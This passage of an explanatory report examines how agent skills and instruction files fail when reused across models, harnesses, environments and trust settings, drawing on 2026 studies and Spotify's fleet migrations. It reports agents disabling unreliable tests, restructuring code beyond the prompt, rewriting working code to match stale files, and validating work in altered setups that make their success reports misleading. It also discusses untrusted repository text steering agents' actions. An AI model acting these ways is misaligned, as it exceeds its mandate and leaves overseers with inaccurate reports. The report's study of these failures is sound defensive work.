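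Instruction authors also rarely choose test repositories at random. They are more likely to try an instruction on projects they know, which probably resemble the context it was written for. An old project that nobody has opened for years may have no chance of being chosen.

Meletis and colleagues point out that departing from random sampling can also help if inspectors concentrate on the animals most at risk. An instruction's author could similarly choose the project with the oldest Java version, the one with the strangest folder layout and the one in another language. This should find more faults per review. The sample's fault rate wouldn't estimate the fleet's average, but an author who wants to repair the instruction may not need that estimate.

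### When the context changes later

Even a check of all 1,000 repositories would describe them only as they were that day. The instruction can fail in the same repository a month later if the context has changed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, notes that changes in interfaces, tools or data formats can invalidate a skill's assumptions even if no one edits the skill.

Sometimes the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on the same prompts. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements left unstated in the prompt, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

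Perhaps more often, a project changes while its context file stays the same. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a case at the software company Supabase. For 13 days after the company's dashboard moved to React 19, a version of a web library, a skill file still instructed agents to avoid that version's patterns. Xu and Wu also built 40 small Python projects in which the context file required one convention and the code used another. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final reports, so a careful user could have caught it. Codex CLI mentioned it in two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI also changed working code to fit the outdated file, which broke the project's tests in 17 of those runs.

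Adding one sentence to the user's instructions, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But that sentence assumes that the documentation is outdated. If a team reused it while still converting its code to a newly documented convention, it would tell agents to keep writing the old style.

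Outdated instructions don't always spoil the result. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports 732 bug-fixing attempts using three real stale lines from active repositories, with each line left stale, corrected or removed. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions. One stale line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, so the command ran no tests. The shell still reported success because the agents passed the command's output through another program to shorten it. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with this line, the first check of the fix tested nothing. The agents usually noticed and found the right folder within a few steps, but none corrected the file, so the stale line would still be there in the next session.

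A software release can make many lines of a skill set obsolete at once. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) examined 105 selected releases from 57 repositories. Every release invalidated part of the skill set written for the previous version, with a median of 92 obsolete lines. Because the releases were selected, we can't infer how often ordinary releases do this.

When a tool's interface changes, an agent's calls often fail in ways that are easy to detect. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, renamed parameters, left outdated examples in tool descriptions and added similar-looking tools. On two benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B got 67 calls wrong that it had got right before the changes, and a simple validator could flag 65 of them as invalid or incomplete. But the experiment only included changes that preserved what each tool does. If a payment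 tool starts reading an amount in cents instead of dollars, the old call is still valid but charges a hundredth of the intended sum.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes of this quiet sort in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one, Python's `sum()` began returning a more accurate total for decimal numbers, which no longer matched the totals stored in a ledger. For each task, they listed every repair that a fixed menu of code fragments allowed, then counted how many of the wrong repairs would pass a check before release. A check on typical inputs let through 41.0% of them. Adding one input written to test the change described in the release notes cut this to 6.5%. The gain was smaller when GPT-5.6-luna wrote whole programs instead of choosing from the menu. Among its few wrong programs that ran without errors, the share passing the check fell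 from 71.3% to 48.1%.

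## Mismatches of model, harness, environment and trust

When a reused instruction fails in a new context, it helps to know which part of the context differs from what the instruction's author assumed. Chen and colleagues built SkVM, a system that adapts skills to the setting they will run in. They sort such failures into mismatches of model, harness and environment. Trust and permission should be added, since some instructions are safe only where the user has good reason to trust the files the agent reads. The strongest model in the SkVM tests, published in April 2026, was Claude Opus 4.6, but later studies found similar mismatches with newer models.

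### A library mistaken for a command

One skill for making slides recommends PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library that a program has to import and that can't be run as a command. With this skill, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 out of 100. Devstral Small, a weaker model, treated PptxGenJS as a command-line tool and kept running commands that could not work. Without the skill, it used a Python library and scored 95. The skill's author presumably didn't think to explain what a library is, because the models most people test with can use one without the explanation.

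Across the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested, adding a skill lowered the score on 15% of tasks. The figure was 7% for Opus 4.6 and 25% for Qwen3-30B.

A weaker model may also leave out steps that the skill never mentions. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared strong and weak models' runs step by step. On one spreadsheet task, GPT-4.1-mini checked only that the workbook had recalculated without errors and did not reopen the file to look at the cells it had changed. Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. Weaker models did worse with the original skill than with no skill in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

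Lan and colleagues then used an automated procedure to write the missing steps into the skill, guided by the strong model's successful runs. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate on the spreadsheet tasks rose to 51.5%. The rewritten skill also raised GPT-5.4's pass rate to 81.3%, which suggests that the strong model had sometimes skipped the unwritten steps.

Some skills transfer well between models. In *SkillCraft* (2026), skills that Claude created worked every time on eight hard tasks, whether Claude, Gemini, GLM or Minimax used them. But the agents called these skills like functions, with set parameters, so there was less prose for a weaker model to misread.

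### Same model, different harness

Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 on a workday-scheduling task in BareAgent, a minimal harness that Chen and colleagues built for their tests. With the same skill in OpenCode, it scored 0 because its JSON output had a malformed key and the program that needed the output could not read it. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the length of the model's input. OpenCode adds extensive documentation about its tools to that input, while BareAgent adds very little.

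An author could hardly have foreseen this, since a scheduling procedure has nothing to do with how much other text the model has to read. This is only one case, but average scores also varied by harness. With the original skills, they differed by up to 13 points between OpenCode and OpenClaw, depending on the model.

The harness can also affect whether an agent opens a skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports that several mid-ranking open-weight models opened the relevant skill on only about a third of tasks in one harness. When they did open it, they followed it about as well as models with twice their overall score. GPT-5.5 ranked first in that harness and Claude Opus 4.8 in Codex, so an author can't pick the best model for a skill from a ranking made in another harness.

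### A missing library

The machine may lack something the instruction needs. When Chen and colleagues removed a required library from two tasks, two Qwen models succeeded in only 33% to 67% of runs and wrote two to four times as many tokens as they did with the library present, many of them on failed workarounds. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time because it identified and installed the missing library, but it wrote 56% to 69% more tokens.

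*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) lists requirements other than libraries, including internet access, settings stored on the machine, an existing project, particular files, a certain state of the repository's history and services that are already running. Ordinary software packages declare their dependencies in a standard form, so an installer can fetch them. Skills have no equivalent, and *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) points out that evidence of a skill's dependencies may be scattered across its metadata, prose and scripts.

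Such conflicts are common. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 1,022 inconsistencies in 488 skills from GitHub. Of these, 35.8% were between the skill and its environment, such as a false assumption about the machine or a dead link.

Still, a good skill can prevent more environment problems than it causes. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), environment and infrastructure problems made up 5.3% of the labelled failures without skills and 0.2% with them. Many machine setup problems are routine, and a skill can tell the agent how to handle them.

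### Repairs that hide the defect

Suppose a skill needs a library that it doesn't declare, and its author tests it only with Opus 4.6. Every run succeeds because the model recovers from the error, and the only signs of trouble are a longer transcript and a larger bill. As Chen and colleagues observe, harnesses don't record a model's corrections of its own errors, so the next run may hit the same problem. A cheaper model may not recover from it.

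Fan and colleagues measured how much this depends on the model. They built 49 tasks, each around one real defect in a published skill, and ran every task with the original skill and with a minimally corrected version. The agents read the skill in 97.1% of the paired runs, so all three models had nearly the same exposure to the defects. What they did next differed:

| Model | Runs in which it followed the defect into failure | Score with the original skill | Score with the corrected skill |
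|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 0.741 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24% | 0.707 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 0.870 | 0.893 |

DeepSeek failed because of these defects less often than the other models, but when it did, it lost about as much of its score as they did. An author who tested only with DeepSeek would wrongly conclude that the defects hardly matter. Agents spent an average of 12.3 turns on the wrong path before they corrected course.

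The tasks were designed to make agents run into the defects, so these rates don't show how often that happens in ordinary use. None of the three models was a leading one, and the strongest current models may recover more often.

A model can also repair a run by dropping the recommended method. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) describes an exam-scheduling task whose skills favour integer programming, a mathematical way of searching for the best timetable. In the Codex harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three with the skills. In one of those runs the system terminated its solver too, but GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method that the task allowed and kept a workable timetable. Someone who saw only the pass would not know that the recommended method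 had failed.

As models improve, missing libraries may well matter less, though repairs will use some extra tokens, because a missing library causes a visible error that the agent can try to fix. A wrong currency or an outdated customer list can cause a silent failure, with no error to prompt a repair. Even a technical repair can mislead. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) documents a pattern in which an agent installs a package, sees its own check pass and hands over work that fails on a machine without that package.

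### Why one fix can undo another

The effect of one part of a context depends on the others, so an author can't test an instruction with each model in one harness, then with one model in each harness, and add up the effects. For example, a capable model can install a missing library only if the harness lets it run commands and the machine has a network connection.

A fix for one mismatch can also cause another. Writing out every step helps a weaker model but lengthens the input, and a long input apparently led Gemini 3 Flash to produce the malformed key in OpenCode. SkVM once caused a similar problem when it added an example file to a chart-making skill to help a model. The file was so long that it triggered parsing errors, and the score fell.

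Cheng and colleagues ran 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. These are the pass rates with skills:

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 47.9% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.9% | 17.2% | 24.5% |

Codex was the best of the three harnesses for GPT-5.5 and the worst for Qwen. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, give a way to measure such effects, which they apply to how often runs finish properly. Let *v*(*m*, *h*) be the result for model *m* in harness *h*. The effect specific to the pairing is

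*v*(*m*, *h*) − (average for *m*) − (average for *h*) + (overall average)

If model and harness acted independently, this would be zero. For the pass rates in the table, it is about +8 points for GPT-5.5 in Codex and −7 for Qwen in Codex. Zhang and colleagues also found that pairing effects could change sign between benchmarks, so results like these may not hold for other work.

Average gains can hide these reversals. Skills raised the average pass rate in all nine of Cheng's pairings, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, and *SkillsBench* (2026) reports gains in all 18 of its pairings. But in the study by Cheng and colleagues, the same skills helped some pairings and hurt others on 32 of the 87 tasks. Some of this is probably chance, since each pairing attempted each task only three times with skills and three times without.

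Testing every combination takes many runs, even with few tasks. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to run eleven models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, in each of four harnesses. With three ways of supplying skills, memory on or off, and three repeats, their four tasks require 3,168 runs. They have published the design but no results yet, so it is unclear how strongly the newest models and harnesses interact.

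### Compiling a skill for its target

A compiler translates a program into a form that a particular machine can run. SkVM applies the same idea to skills, treating the skill as the program and the model in its harness as the machine.

It starts by profiling each pairing of model and harness. Chen and colleagues analysed 15,063 skills and identified 26 basic capabilities, such as writing shell commands, doing arithmetic and following a procedure. Combinations of these describe most of what skills require. Each capability has levels. For running commands, level 1 means a single command, level 2 adds parameters and relative file paths (paths that depend on the current folder), and level 3 means a chain of several steps. Small tests establish which level the pairing reaches. Each pairing needs profiling only once, which took 7.3 minutes and cost about 3 cents for Devstral Small, and took 31.1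 minutes and cost about 8 cents for Qwen3-30B.

When a user installs a skill, SkVM breaks it into tasks, works out the level of each capability the tasks require and compares this with the profile. If the model falls slightly short, SkVM rewrites the instructions to demand less. For example, one slide-making skill used relative file paths, which the target model couldn't handle reliably, so SkVM replaced them with full paths. If the gap is too large, SkVM looks for another way to get the same result, such as using SQL, a database language, for a model that is weak at Python.

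In the next step, environment binding, SkVM lists the libraries, command-line tools and system services that the skill needs, including those its text only implies. It then checks whether the machine has each one. If something is missing, SkVM works out how to supply it and writes a script that checks and repairs the setup before the skill runs. If the script fails, the model receives the script's output and has to solve the problem itself.

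Some gaps appear only in use, so SkVM also logs failures and retries. When a skill keeps failing, SkVM looks for a cause the runs have in common. If the cause is a gap in the skill rather than a peculiarity of one task, SkVM recompiles the skill using the logs and any corrections the model made during the runs. It goes back to the earlier version if the new one does worse.

Together these steps raised task completion by an average of 15.3%. Compiled skills lowered completion on 4.5% of tasks, compared with 15% for the originals, and the largest gap between OpenCode and OpenClaw shrank from 13 points to 5. When libraries were missing, environment binding restored all three models tested to their scores on a fully equipped machine. The weakest models gained most, while stronger ones benefited mainly by using fewer tokens, with savings of up to about 40%.

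SkVM's limits follow from what it checks. Chen and colleagues define a capability by whether the output has the right structure, and their environment checks test whether a piece of software is present. For the earlier instruction to add up last month's invoices, SkVM could make sure that the machine has a spreadsheet library and that the model can use it. It would not detect that the invoices are in different currencies, or that the company counts a sale when the customer pays rather than when the invoice goes out. Recompilation doesn't close this gap, because it depends on a failed run, a retry or a person's complaint, and a plausible wrong total may cause none of these.

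### Whose setup notes?

"Follow the project's setup notes" is a sensible instruction in a developer's own repository, because the colleagues who wrote the notes could probably run commands on the team's machines anyway. In a repository downloaded from a stranger, the same instruction lets the stranger decide what the agent does with the developer's permissions, even if the model, harness and machine are the same.

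*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) uses the term "trust boundary" for a place where assumptions about integrity, confidentiality or authorization may fail. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the material. The instruction about setup notes crosses such a boundary when it moves to the stranger's repository, but its wording stays the same.

An agent with too few permissions usually gets an error, but if it has too many, the action goes through. An instruction to clear out old files might be harmless when one team runs it in its own storage but destructive when the agent has access to several teams' storage. *SoK*, the survey of agent skills, therefore recommends that the software running the agent enforce the boundary between teams rather than rely on the skill to respect it.

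For a coding agent, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. Everything from the working repository or a command's output is untrusted, including configuration files that any contributor can edit. By this standard, even the setup notes in a small team's own repository are untrusted. The agent can still read and use these notes, which it often needs to build the project. In the paper's design, the harness checks each action against permissions stored outside the conversation, so no text the agent reads can grant it new permissions.

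Trust also differs from the other parts of the context because somebody may want the assumption to fail. A missing library is an accident, but *SoK* points out that an adversary who controls part of a skill's surroundings can change what the skill does without editing it. Reviewing the skill's text, signing it and pinning its version help to show that the skill is the one its author wrote, but they provide no assurance about the files it will encounter. Random sampling is also less informative here, because an adversary can choose a case that the sample missed.

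A stated precondition such as "only in repositories that we own" helps if the agent can check it reliably. In *SoK*, a skill's applicability condition is a function that determines whether the skill applies, given the agent's observations and goal. If those observations come from a stranger's repository, the stranger can influence the result. The check needs a source that the repository's contributors can't edit, such as a list of approved repositories in the harness's settings.

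The survey also proposes four levels of trust for skills. At the first, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, it can also read the instructions, though this restricts the agent only if the harness blocks actions at that level. At the third, the skill can act under supervision or within a restricted environment. At the fourth, it acts without approval for each step, within set permissions and under monitoring. A skill can reach the fourth level after behaving reliably over many supervised runs. This rule is weak for a reused instruction, because a hundred good runs on colleagues' setup notes are little evidence of how the skill will behave on a stranger's. It would be safer to grant the fourth level for particular repositories and have the skill start again under supervision elsewhere.

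## Relevant-looking guidance that does not fit the task

A skill can be the wrong procedure for a task even when the model and harness are suitable and every library it needs is installed. The mismatch is easy to miss because the skill usually covers the right subject. For example, an agent asked to add a summary table to a workbook will reasonably open a spreadsheet skill, but that skill's way of building tables may not suit the workbook.

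### Choosing a skill from its description

An agent decides whether to open a skill from its name and a short description, so a useful description covers both what the skill does and when to use it. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 138,133 different SKILL.md files from 20,556 public repositories and found that 52.3% had no guidance on when to use the skill. For example, the description "Creates database migrations" would match almost any request to change a database. Adding "Use when the project has no migration tool of its own" would let an agent rule the skill out in many projects.

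Zhang and colleagues tested whether faulty descriptions make skills harder to find, using 20,000 of the skills. They built a query from each skill's metadata and checked whether a simple word-matching search of the descriptions ranked that skill first. It did for 88.5% of skills with sound descriptions and 82.6% of those with faulty ones. When the queries came only from names and file paths, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%. These gaps are modest, and they might shrink in harnesses such as Claude Code, where a language model chooses the skill. The test also measured only whether the search found a skill, and a skill that ranks first can still be wrong for the task.

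*SkillSeam* (2026) describes a test in which vague wording did more damage. The original skill descriptions gave yes-or-no conditions that an agent could observe. Replacing them with vague descriptions raised the number of tasks with conflicts over which skill to use from 3 to 30 out of 32. Agents loaded nearly four times as much skill text, but accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, so the problem was barely visible in the final answers.

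Some skill descriptions include claims that the skill's instructions don't support. *Skill++* (2026) audited 85 skills that a selection system had picked instead of the ones a task required, and found this problem in 18 of them. The share among all skills is probably lower, because the audit covered only mistaken choices.

Long lists of skills cause a different problem. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave three open-weight models 82 tasks and the skills each task needed, then added irrelevant skills to the list. Agents opened 73.6% of the needed skills when no irrelevant ones were added but 27.4% when 1,000 were added, and in about half of those runs they opened no skill at all. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full list, they picked 73.9% of the needed ones, so most of the loss came from having to choose while also doing the task.

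Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar drop on a smaller set of 37 tasks, from 81.3% to 30.9%, while its success rate over three attempts barely changed (64.9% to 62.2%). A team that tracked only finished tasks could easily miss that its agents had stopped reading its skills.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, each task had one intended skill in a pool of others, and opening that skill was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. A related skill sometimes gave enough help, and the intended one sometimes conflicted with how the task had to be done.

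### Relevance and usefulness

Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* that "relevance is not applicability." They tested 20 skills for logical reasoning and medical calculation by running 240 questions with and without the relevant skill.

| | Correct without the skill | Wrong without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with the skill** | 204 | 23 |
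| **Wrong with the skill** | 7 | 6 |

Let *b* be the share of questions that the model got right both with and without the skill, *h* the share it got right only with the skill, and *d* the share it got right only without it. A log of the runs with a skill shows a success rate of *b* + *h*, here 94.6%, which makes the skills look excellent. Their actual benefit is *h* − *d*, or 9.6% − 2.9% = 6.7 percentage points, because the model could answer most of the questions without them. Some of the seven reversals may also be chance, since each question ran only once with a skill and once without.

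An author who tries a skill in their own setup and sees it succeed has this kind of log, with no runs to compare it against. A model that picks skills by topic usually doesn't correct for this. In a test on 160 new questions, a model that could choose whether to load the relevant skill loaded it for 98.8% of them. A rule based on the earlier paired runs loaded it for only 26.3%, but both had a success rate of 91.3%. The rate was 81.9% when no skills were loaded. These were text-only skills for questions with short answers, and a skill that directs work on someone's files can do harm in more ways.

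### Failures traced to a skill

When an agent fails with a skill loaded, the cause may be the difficulty of the task rather than the skill. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* therefore compares pairs of runs that have the same task, files, tests, model and harness, and differ only in the skill. The tasks came from *SkillsBench* and *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode. For each of the benchmarks' own skills, the researchers also found up to five public skills with similar names and descriptions.

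They treated a failed run with one skill as a candidate for a failure caused by the skill if a run with no skill, or with another of these skills, passed the tests. They also collected efficiency regressions, in which both runs passed but one used more tokens and more time, at least one of which more than doubled. This gave 665 candidates. After removing duplicates, unclear cases and cases where the tests were probably at fault, they kept 125 failures and 182 efficiency regressions, and used the agents' transcripts to assign each a cause.

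| What went wrong | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the task done incorrectly | 46 | Net exports given as a fraction of GDP instead of a percentage |
| Part of the task left out | 36 | A required setting for the model was missing, as it was from the skill's example |
| Too much procedure to finish the task | 4 | Audits and setup used up the budget |
| Work put in the wrong place | 24 | Files followed the usual package layout instead of the path in the task |
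| Mismatch with the test environment | 13 | The agent tested against a different version of a library |
| Skill applied outside its scope | 2 | A skill for building applications led the agent to skip files that a library task required |

The first three rows (86 cases) are faults in carrying out the task itself. In the net exports example, the formula was (exports − imports) / GDP, which is correct in a workbook that reports fractions. This workbook needed percentages, so every value was 100 times too small. The spreadsheet gave no error, so outside a benchmark this would have been a silent failure.

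Only two failures came from applying a skill outside its scope, but this is weak evidence that agents are good at avoiding irrelevant skills. The researchers had filtered out off-topic skills before running anything, so the study couldn't have found many such failures.

The 125 failures don't give a failure rate, because the researchers searched for failures, tried extra skills to find more, and removed duplicates. In 87 of the 125, the successful comparison run used a different skill, which shows that the task was solvable, but the agent might also have failed without any skill. In the other 38, the agent passed without a skill.

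Of the 182 efficiency regressions, 114 came from extra work that the skill prompted, most often repeated testing and checking (67 cases). Another 46 came from the length of the skill's text and reference material, and 22 from installing or repairing software. A final checklist may suit the major release it was written for, but an agent may also work through all of it after changing one line.

Following a skill only partway can be worse than not having it. *Skill-Use* compares 779 runs in which the agent opened the intended skill against runs of the same tasks by the same models without skills. When an agent's score for using the skill was below about 0.5, it completed less of the task than it did with no skill. It had adopted the skill's tools or format but not completed its procedure, so the result was neither what the skill called for nor what the model would have produced by itself.

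### Checks that pass in a changed environment

In eight of the 13 environment cases, the agent changed its setup because of the skill and then tested its work there. One task was to add a report module to the source code of openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. The repository's copy was old and didn't load, because it imported a component from a place where it no longer exists in current versions of Python.

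The agent installed a modern release of openpyxl, switched to a temporary folder, removed the repository from Python's import path, and checked its work there. The benchmark's tests failed because they loaded the module from the repository, where the old code was still broken. In the comparison run, the agent fixed the outdated import in the repository and passed.

An agent in this position can honestly report that its module works. It did test the module, but in a setup that existed only during that run. Telling it to test more thoroughly probably wouldn't help, because the extra tests would run in the same altered setup. A final check in a fresh copy of the original environment would expose the fault.

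### Software skills that mostly changed nothing

Han and colleagues come closer to measuring how often skills help or harm, because they tested every skill in their sample on a fixed set of tasks. They chose 49 public software-engineering skills, matched each to a real GitHub project and prepared 565 tasks, about ten per skill. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task with and without the skill. Seven skills raised the pass rate, 39 made no difference and three lowered it. The average pass rate rose from 89.8% to 91.0% with the skills, while token use rose by 10.5%.

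The counts of seven helpful and three harmful skills are shaky. The agent passed one fewer task with each of the three harmful skills and one more with five of the seven helpful ones, which could easily be chance. The benchmark also left little room for improvement, since the agent passed every task without the skill for 24 of the 39 skills that made no difference.

A single failed task can still be informative if the agent's output shows where the mistake came from. One of the three harmful skills covers Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of a large application. The task was to write settings for a service that uses the gRPC protocol and must verify who is calling it. Without the skill, the agent got this right. One of the skill's seven templates showed the two kinds of settings the task required, but for an older version of Linkerd's format and a different protocol.

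The agent copied both details from the template. It also added a field that doesn't exist in any version of Linkerd and a network rule that the task didn't require. A template on a more distant subject might have done less harm, because the agent would have had to work out the values itself.

File paths could carry over in the same way. Suppose a task requires files in `ci/`, but the skill's template uses `.github/workflows/`, GitHub's folder for automated jobs. An agent that copies the template's path will put the files in the wrong folder. The path is correct for many projects on GitHub, so a reviewer reading the skill alone would have no reason to object to it.

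### What a scan of skill files can find

Running every public skill on real tasks would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues scanned the text of their 138,133 files with 31 automatic checks. At least one check found a defect in 91.8% of the files. This figure overstates the problem because it includes formatting faults. For example, 44.3% of the files repeat the skill's name as a heading, which wastes a few tokens but may do no other harm.

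Portability defects are more relevant to reuse, and the scan found them in 5.8% of files. They include a hard-coded model name, a platform-specific file path and a command that works on only one operating system. Safety defects include passwords in the text, deletion commands with no safeguard and options that skip safety checks. They appeared in 18.9% of skills with a marker of AI generation and 8.2% of the rest, or about 9.7% overall. AI authorship may not have caused the higher rate, since careless authors may be more likely to leave such markers in.

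According to Zhang and colleagues, the safety rates are upper bounds. The checks look for text patterns that a skill for security audits may contain for good reason. The portability rate is probably too low. A pattern search can find "gpt-4o" or a Mac-only command, but a skill that assumes all invoices are in one currency may contain no word that such a search would flag.

They also tested automatic repair by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 200 defective skills, each with a list of its defects and the relevant guidelines. It fixed 58.4% of the defects and introduced only 0.06 new ones per skill. It fixed none of the instructions that bypassed safety checks or resembled prompt injection, though the sample contained few of these.

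These repairs counted as successful if they removed the defects, whether or not agents then did better work with the skill. This matters most when the defect is missing guidance on when to use the skill. A model can add a sentence beginning "Use when", but if the skill's author never recorded where the procedure works, the added sentence is a guess.

### Average gains from curated skills

Good skills can help a lot when they fit the task. SkillsBench pairs 87 tasks with skills that people selected and reviewed for quality. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On a task that involved identifying flood risks from river data, agents without a skill often improvised their statistics and passed in 1.9% of runs. With a skill that named the method the US Geological Survey uses, they passed in 68.5%.

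This is a gain of 16.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the 49 skills that Han and colleagues tested. Selection explains part of the difference. SkillsBench's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they took skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a 12-point scale, while public skills in general averaged 6.2. The 16.6 points are therefore an estimate of how much a good skill helps on a task that needs one. A skill that an agent picks from a public collection based on its description will probably help less.

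The gain was also larger in natural science (28.8 points) than in software engineering (11.6 points), perhaps because models already know more about programming than about specialised scientific procedures.

Having agents write their own skills didn't work as a substitute. In three combinations, one agent wrote skills for a task and a fresh agent then attempted the task with them. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of 12 audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the generated skill.

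Even with curated skills, agents did worse than with no skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, so some of these drops may be due to chance. But the transcripts show a recurring cause. The skill prescribed a method that was correct in principle but too heavy for the task, or that replaced a better approach the model would have used without it. The skill didn't state when the method was unsuitable or include a simpler alternative.

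## Failures that pass the checks: reports from large-scale reuse

A company that runs one instruction across its own repositories may never learn which results were wrong, because it has only its ordinary checks and reviewers and lacks the hidden tests that reveal wrong results in a benchmark. Spotify's engineers gave the fullest account of such reuse in a series of posts about their coding agent between November 2025 and April 2026.

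### From a migration script to a prompt

Spotify's Fleet Management system applies the same change to thousands of software components. In each repository it opens a pull request, a proposed change that the team owning the code can review before merging. Engineers used to write each change as a program that edits code. This worked for simple jobs, such as raising a library's version number, but handling unusual cases made the programs unwieldy. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* reports that one script for updating Java dependencies grew to more than 20,000 lines.

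In 2025 the company began replacing such scripts with prompts to a coding agent, usually Claude Code, and left the rest of the system unchanged. Teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests when the first post appeared. By March 2026 they were merging 1,000 every ten days, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by two Spotify engineers. Scripts could already migrate about 70% of the fleet in under a week. The engineers wanted the agent for the edge cases in the other 30%, where an author's assumptions are most likely to be false.

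A script often leaves code alone or crashes if its author didn't foresee that code, while an agent usually attempts something. The second part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents as too eager to act. This causes trouble when a team reuses a prompt across repositories, because the task is impossible in some of them. Spotify advises stating in the prompt when the agent should not act. Its example is the AutoValue prompt discussed earlier, with the exception for old Java versions.

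The engineers also saw two common mistakes in their colleagues' prompts. Some prompts were so general that the agent had to guess the intended result. Others were meant to cover every case and failed at the first one they left out. The engineers admitted that they were "flying mostly by intuition", with no structured way to compare prompts or models, and asked how anyone could know whether a merged change had solved the original problem.

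### Why a passing change can be the worst outcome

The third part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* lists three ways a run can fail:

- The agent produces no pull request. This is a minor annoyance, since somebody can make the change by hand.
- The pull request fails continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on a proposed change. An engineer then has to decide whether the half-broken code is worth repairing.
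- The pull request passes CI but the code does the wrong thing.

Spotify considers the last of these the most serious. It erodes trust in the automation, is hard for reviewers to spot among thousands of changes, and can break a live service if merged.

The ranking makes sense even if such errors are rare. At 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days, a hypothetical error rate of 1% would put one wrong change into production every day. Spotify's posts don't give the actual rate.

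Spotify blames failures during and after CI on thin test coverage, on agents that make changes beyond what the prompt asked for, and on agents that can't work out how to run the builds and tests. A fault in the prompt can also cause such failures, as it did in the earlier Java example, where the prompt omitted array fields.

### Verifiers and a model judge

Spotify's main defence is a set of verifiers, which are automatic checks on the agent's result. The agent calls one "verify" tool, which selects the relevant checks. For example, the Maven verifier runs if the repository's top folder contains `pom.xml`, the configuration file for the Java build tool Maven. Many verifiers return only the relevant error messages after a failure and a very short confirmation after a success. The relevant verifiers also run before the agent opens a pull request, and a failure blocks the pull request.

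This removes one group of hidden assumptions from the prompt, because the prompt's author no longer has to know how each repository builds. Spotify found this easier than relying on context files, since its thousands of repositories have very different build configurations. But the verifiers also contained assumptions. At first they ran only on Linux machines with x86 processors, so they couldn't check iPhone apps, which need a Mac to build. By June 2026 the agent could run builds on several operating systems, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*.

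Some agents did more than the prompt asked, such as restructuring code or disabling unreliable tests, and a build can still succeed after such changes. Spotify therefore added a judge, a second language model that received the original prompt and the diff (the lines the agent had added and removed). Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had done work outside the prompt. The agent corrected its work in half of those cases.

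These figures do not show how accurate the judge was. Spotify had not yet evaluated it on cases with known answers, and some of its vetoes were mistakes. According to InfoQ, the team found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes. They eventually removed it and found that verification steps in the prompts were enough for newer models.

The judge could also approve a wrong change because it matched the prompt, for example if the prompt asked for records in place of AutoValue classes and the diff contained exactly that. The code that compares two of these objects may be in a file the agent never edited, and then the diff wouldn't include it. A model that knows Java well might still object to the array field, but the judge's task was to compare the diff with the prompt, and the omission was in the prompt.

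### Guessing which field replaces which

The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* covers a migration in which most of these checks were missing. Spotify was retiring two heavily used datasets. About 1,800 data pipelines (programs that read data and transform it for other uses) depended on them directly and had to switch to new versions within six months. The pipelines used three frameworks. Code for BigQuery Runner and dbt, which both use SQL, looks much alike across the company, but code for Scio, which uses the programming language Scala, varies widely from team to team.

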